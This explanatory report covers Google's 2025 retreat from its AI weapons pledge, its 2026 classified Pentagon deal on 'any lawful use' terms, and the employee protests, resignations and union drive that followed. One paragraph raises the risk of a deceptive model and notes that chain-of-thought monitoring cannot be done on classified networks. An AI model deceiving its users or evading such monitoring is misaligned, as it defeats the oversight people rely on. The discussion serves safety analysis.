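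- **Meta** opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, argued that this would help establish American leadership in a global race. Meta made the change as an exception to its acceptable use policy, which forbade military use, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*.
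- **Anthropic** began offering its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies at about the same time, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes.

Ng's newsletter said that the three companies had "removed their restrictions" on military work. That overstates the change, since OpenAI still had a ban on weapons and Meta's exception was limited. Still, Google had a commercial reason to reconsider its principles regardless of who was president.

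A long preparation would rebut the charge that Google revised its principles to please Trump, but the company could also have spent that time preparing to compete for contracts. The BBC reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that week that it would spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, 29% more than Wall Street had expected. TechCrunch observed that many technology companies hoped to recoup such investments through military partnerships.

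Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, suggested another motive. In an April 2025 interview that Turner quotes, he said he was "very disappointed" and speculated that Google had worried about how the administration would treat it if it wouldn't make weapons. He stressed that he had no inside information.

Google very likely revised the principles partly to win contracts. Hassabis came close to saying so when he told Perrigo that working with governments would open up regulated industries. Google's leaders may also have sincerely believed that democracies needed their help. Because both motives supported the same decision, the public evidence can't show how much each mattered.

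### Vague promises and hollow ones

Amnesty International was mainly worried about what Google might now sell. In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), its researcher Matt Mahmoudi listed mass surveillance, software that generates targets to "speed up the decision to kill", and drones for semi-automated signature strikes, which are attacks on people chosen for their pattern of behaviour without being identified. He asked Google to reverse the change and governments to pass binding rules. His warning about targeting is well founded, at least for custom software, but he overstated what the old text said about surveillance.

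Other groups objected to the vagueness of the new text. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called its reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and wanted Google to detail the safeguards it would use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) criticized "imprecise commitments", though the words it quoted came from the blog post, not the principles. The privacy center also noted that Google had acted shortly after President Trump overturned President Biden's executive order on AI safety, when the center believed AI needed more safeguards.

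On 19 February, three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai to ask for Google's reasons (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They also asked for details of any weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, or products likely to cause overall harm that Google was developing or had deployed. These categories came from the list Google had just deleted. The senators asked Google to promise to consult workers, experts and affected communities before any AI development that conflicted with the 2018 principles, and to reply by 7 March. No reply appears to be public, though Google may have answered privately.

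Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to *Wired* that the company had dropped its commitment without input from employees or the public. This objection holds even if Google was right to drop it. Google had made the commitment after its own employees protested, so they had some claim to be heard before the company withdrew it.

Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years applying the principles at Google Cloud, wrote on the social network Bluesky, "The last bastion is gone." She added that Google had stood alone in how clearly it said what it would build. She told VentureBeat that people already had little trust in big technology companies, and that "every move that even appears to remove guardrails creates more distrust". In her view, the exclusions were useful to Google as well as to the public, because customers could see what it would not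 do.

Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team and says the company fired her, told *Wired* that it was better not to pretend to have principles like Google's old ones than to write them down and do the opposite. Human Rights Watch also doubted how closely Google had followed the old principles, but it pointed out that workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project.

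Project Nimbus gives both sides some support. When an employee asked Walker how the contract complied with the AI Principles, he pointed only to the terms of service, an answer Gebru could fairly call hollow. But the written promise had at least given the employee something specific to ask about.

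## Google's military work under the 2025 principles

When Google employees next tried to stop a large military deal, in spring 2026, they had no current company promise on weapons to cite. Google had spent the previous year preparing for classified work. In May 2025 Google Cloud said it was authorised to handle secret Defense Department data on systems cut off from the internet, and that customers could use Gemini there and at the top-secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the Pentagon also signed agreements that year with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors until July to accept "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use a model for anything the law permits. Google had accepted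 such terms for unclassified work by late February, according to press reports that Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, passed on to colleagues.

### The classified agreement

Google signed the classified deal on 27 April, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). A company spokesperson said Google had amended its existing Pentagon contract to provide access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The Information reported that the Pentagon could use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The Jerusalem Post noted that classified networks handle work including mission planning and weapons targeting. On 1 May the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks.

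The full terms are secret, and the public knows them mostly through anonymous sources. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, one source said the two sides had agreed that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording does not cover surveillance of people abroad. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or to mass surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance within the United States with appropriate human oversight and control. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons also uses the word "appropriate".

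The language probably does not bind the Pentagon at all. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reported that Google cannot veto the government's uses and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner concludes that the deal contains no binding concession to employees' ethical concerns, and that its restrictions are weaker than those OpenAI obtained. EconoTimes, however, cites a BBC report that the agreement limits both uses. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a contract can state a limit without giving the supplier any means to enforce it. Such a limit may still have some value, since an official who ignored it would face awkward questions if the breach became public. But Google would be unlikely to learn of a breach, and the reported terms give it no power to stop one.

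Anthropic's experience shows the risk of refusing. Its Pentagon contract prohibited lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February 2026 the department demanded that it drop those limits. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Google signed two months after seeing the government punish a competitor for refusing. Google also had vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not. Turner had warned senior colleagues that Google's antitrust troubles and its large share of government contracts would make it likely to give in.

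### The agreement under the 2018 text

The 2018 principles would probably not have stopped Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon, because they barred weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. They did not stop Google from signing the Project Nimbus contract, even though its staff had warned that they would see little of how the technology was used.

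The case against the agreement rests on its terms. The weapons exclusion also covered a technology's main "implementation". A version of Gemini that runs on a targeting network, with filters Google has loosened at the customer's request, could well directly facilitate injury, and loosening them is less like renting out a standard product. The surveillance exclusion is even harder to reconcile with the deal, because it referred to internationally accepted norms, while the contract refers to what is lawful, presumably under American law. The two can differ widely. Turner reminded colleagues that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom he thought were probably innocent fishermen.

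The 2018 principles are better read as allowing Google to sell Gemini to the Pentagon, but not on terms that permitted any lawful use. American law permits some autonomous weapons, so those terms contradicted Google's public promise to stay out of weapons. To keep both the customer and the promise, Google would have needed enforceable exceptions in the contract, similar to those Anthropic defended. Google's reviewers might not have insisted on them, given what they approved for Nimbus.

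### Weighing uses that Google cannot see

Under the 2025 principles, the agreement had to pass only the benefit-risk test. But reviewers cannot estimate the risks of uses they don't know about. Turner guesses that Google supplies servers that run Gemini inside the Pentagon's isolated network, reasoning that no commander would send secret plans to Google's data centres. Google would then see neither the questions nor the answers. He notes that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, the company's model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

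Google could still apply the test to the customer as a whole, without tracking each use. Its reviewers could look at the Pentagon's rules and record, and at the courts and committees that supervise it. They might reasonably decide that the armed forces would do far more good than harm with Gemini. But that judgement could become outdated. A new defence secretary could rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons soon after the review, and the contract would cover whatever the new rules allowed.

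The secrecy also makes it harder for Google to keep its promise to monitor its systems. Turner, who worked on AI safety, worries about a model that deceives its users. One of the best ways to catch such a model is to read its chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem. Google discusses this method in its Frontier Safety Framework, but its specialists cannot read those notes on a classified network. The Pentagon could train its own people to read them, but Turner doubts that it will by default.

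Since the revision, Google has reportedly stopped bidding for a contract involving military drones. Turner, who has little reason to flatter the company, sees this as evidence that its ethics review can sometimes stop a project. If he is right, the benefit-risk test led Google to refuse work in the area where it had dropped the most restrictions, which suggests that the 2025 principles do impose some restraint. However, the company's reasons are not public, and the principles would not prevent it from bidding for a similar contract next year.

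The drone bid also differed from the classified deal in that a drone contract has a specific purpose a reviewer can object to, which matters for the test. Once the Pentagon has Gemini on "any lawful use" terms, it can apply the model to drones or anything else without telling Google. Turner argues that under such a contract, Google's executives avoid warnings that might have made them uncomfortable.

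### The attempt to stop the deal

Turner began his campaign in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. The campaign broadened in late February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. He focused on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, because he thought Google would care about losing Dean but not about losing 100 ordinary engineers. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to intervene. In March, Dean and other AI researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to The New York Times, the Google signatures added to some officials' fears that the company might back out again, as it had with Maven.

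Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use" terms. He didn't believe them, and used his holidays to write a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Besides the contract limits, he proposed a seven-person review body, with two members from the cloud division. Members would step aside from deals they had worked on, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but would have to disclose that they had done so in a yearly report to all AI staff. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from dismantling the body as quietly as Google had weakened its 2018 principles.

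Turner says that lawyers who specialise in military and surveillance matters thought well of the framework. Its weak point was that the chief scientist would appoint the review body. Turner chose that arrangement because he was counting on Dean, but Dean did not take up the idea when they had lunch in March, and he had left Google by early August. No public evidence indicates that he left because of the Pentagon deal.

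Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, Google's chief executive for AI, on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him to their subordinates. The subordinates liked the framework but told him an answer would take months. Turner never got an assessment from the senior staff, and learned of the deal from a group chat late at night. The framework might have failed on its merits, but Google apparently signed the deal without finding out whether it was a workable alternative.

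On the day Google signed the deal, more than 560 employees published an open letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported. The number of signatories soon passed 600. Turner also signed the letter, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit.

Kent Walker defended the contract the next day, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a statement in which Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies that support national security. The consortium is relevant because the Pentagon had other suppliers and would have gone ahead without Gemini. But pointing to it is a poor answer to the employees' letter,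 because they had asked what Google should do, and what OpenAI and xAI do does not settle that.

In October Google replied more specifically, telling the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its use policies and AI principles and that employees have channels for raising concerns, EconoTimes reported. Turner had used those channels, going as high as Hassabis. Since the principles no longer exclude anything, a review against them means that somebody at Google weighed the benefits and risks and found the balance acceptable. Google has not published that assessment.

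### Leaving and staying

Few people left over the deal at first. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). Turner identifies the director as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security, and said that summer that he knew of nobody else who had quit for the same reason. Turner left on 9 June.

Two more researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He left about five months later and then told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for safe use of AI in military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on making power grids more efficient, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after news of the deal, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns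 in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". Her objections predated the Pentagon deal and went back to Project Nimbus.

Liguori spoke out despite a clause in her contract that barred her from disparaging the company for life. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reported that an executive told British staff in early November that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. This concession may help outsiders learn more about how Google applies its principles, but it did not change the contracts.

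Turner thinks some of those who stayed should not have done so quietly. Hassabis, Dean and Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, had all signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants AI for such weapons, Google has given up the power to refuse, and the signers went on building the model. Turner says they should explain how this fits the pledge, announce that they no longer hold to it, or resign. If they do none of these, he argues, governments and companies will learn that safety-minded people don't act even when someone crosses their clearest line, and will take their next promise less seriously.

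The Pentagon has been open about its interest in autonomous weapons, and Google has reportedly agreed to adjust the model's safety filters on request. A signer could still argue that permitting a use is different from supporting it, just as steelmakers do not support everything that people build with steel. That comparison is weaker here because Google was not selling an ordinary product to a buyer whose plans it could not guess.

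There is also a practical case for staying. Hassabis told his biographer that he had given up on legal structures to keep AI safe and preferred to build trust, so that he would have a say when safety questions came up. People who leave lose that say, perhaps to someone with fewer scruples. Liguori similarly argued for protesting from within, until the strain became too much for her. The abandoned drone bid suggests that insiders can sometimes stop a project, and the public would rarely hear about contracts that they improved.

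Turner asks what Hassabis's position has achieved, since the classified deal contains no binding limits. The question is fair, though Turner is partly guessing about what happened inside Google. He infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, and believes that such a threat could have stopped the deal. Outsiders cannot check either claim. His request for an explanation is the hardest to dismiss, because someone who signed the pledge can give one without giving up the job or the pledge. Explaining would carry some risk for Google, whose customer had just punished another company for disagreeing in public. But Hassabis said in 2025 that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he could at least say how he reconciles that with the contract.

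### Why the protest failed this time

Google let the Maven contract lapse after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it. Roughly a seventh as many signed in protest in 2026, and Google kept that deal. The Maven protesters had no exclusion list to cite, since Google wrote the list because of their success, so its removal does not by itself explain the different outcome.

Other things had changed since Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over that project, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees' influence and made it harder for them to organise. Google also had more money at stake, up to $200 million compared with about $15 million for Maven. It had good reason to fear the government's reaction, and competitors had already signed. Critics in 2026 also had a less distinct target, because they could point only to what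 the Pentagon might do with a model that millions of people use for other things.

DeepMind's London staff have tried to recover some of that influence by forming a union. In early May the Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Google pointed out that only union members had voted. According to Nolan, the workers want Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

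Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Reuters (2026) reported that if talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organisers, reported that by 1 December a ballot of about 1,200 London employees was approaching.

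Winning the ballot may not give staff a say over military contracts. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a DeepMind spokesperson described the original request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues that staff may not negotiate over which projects they work on. If that position holds, the union will have to rely, as Turner did, on Google's fear of losing researchers it cannot easily replace. An organised workforce of 1,200 could pose a more credible threat than a single scientist, but the organisers have not called a strike, and Liguori told Steinhorn that they were not close to one.
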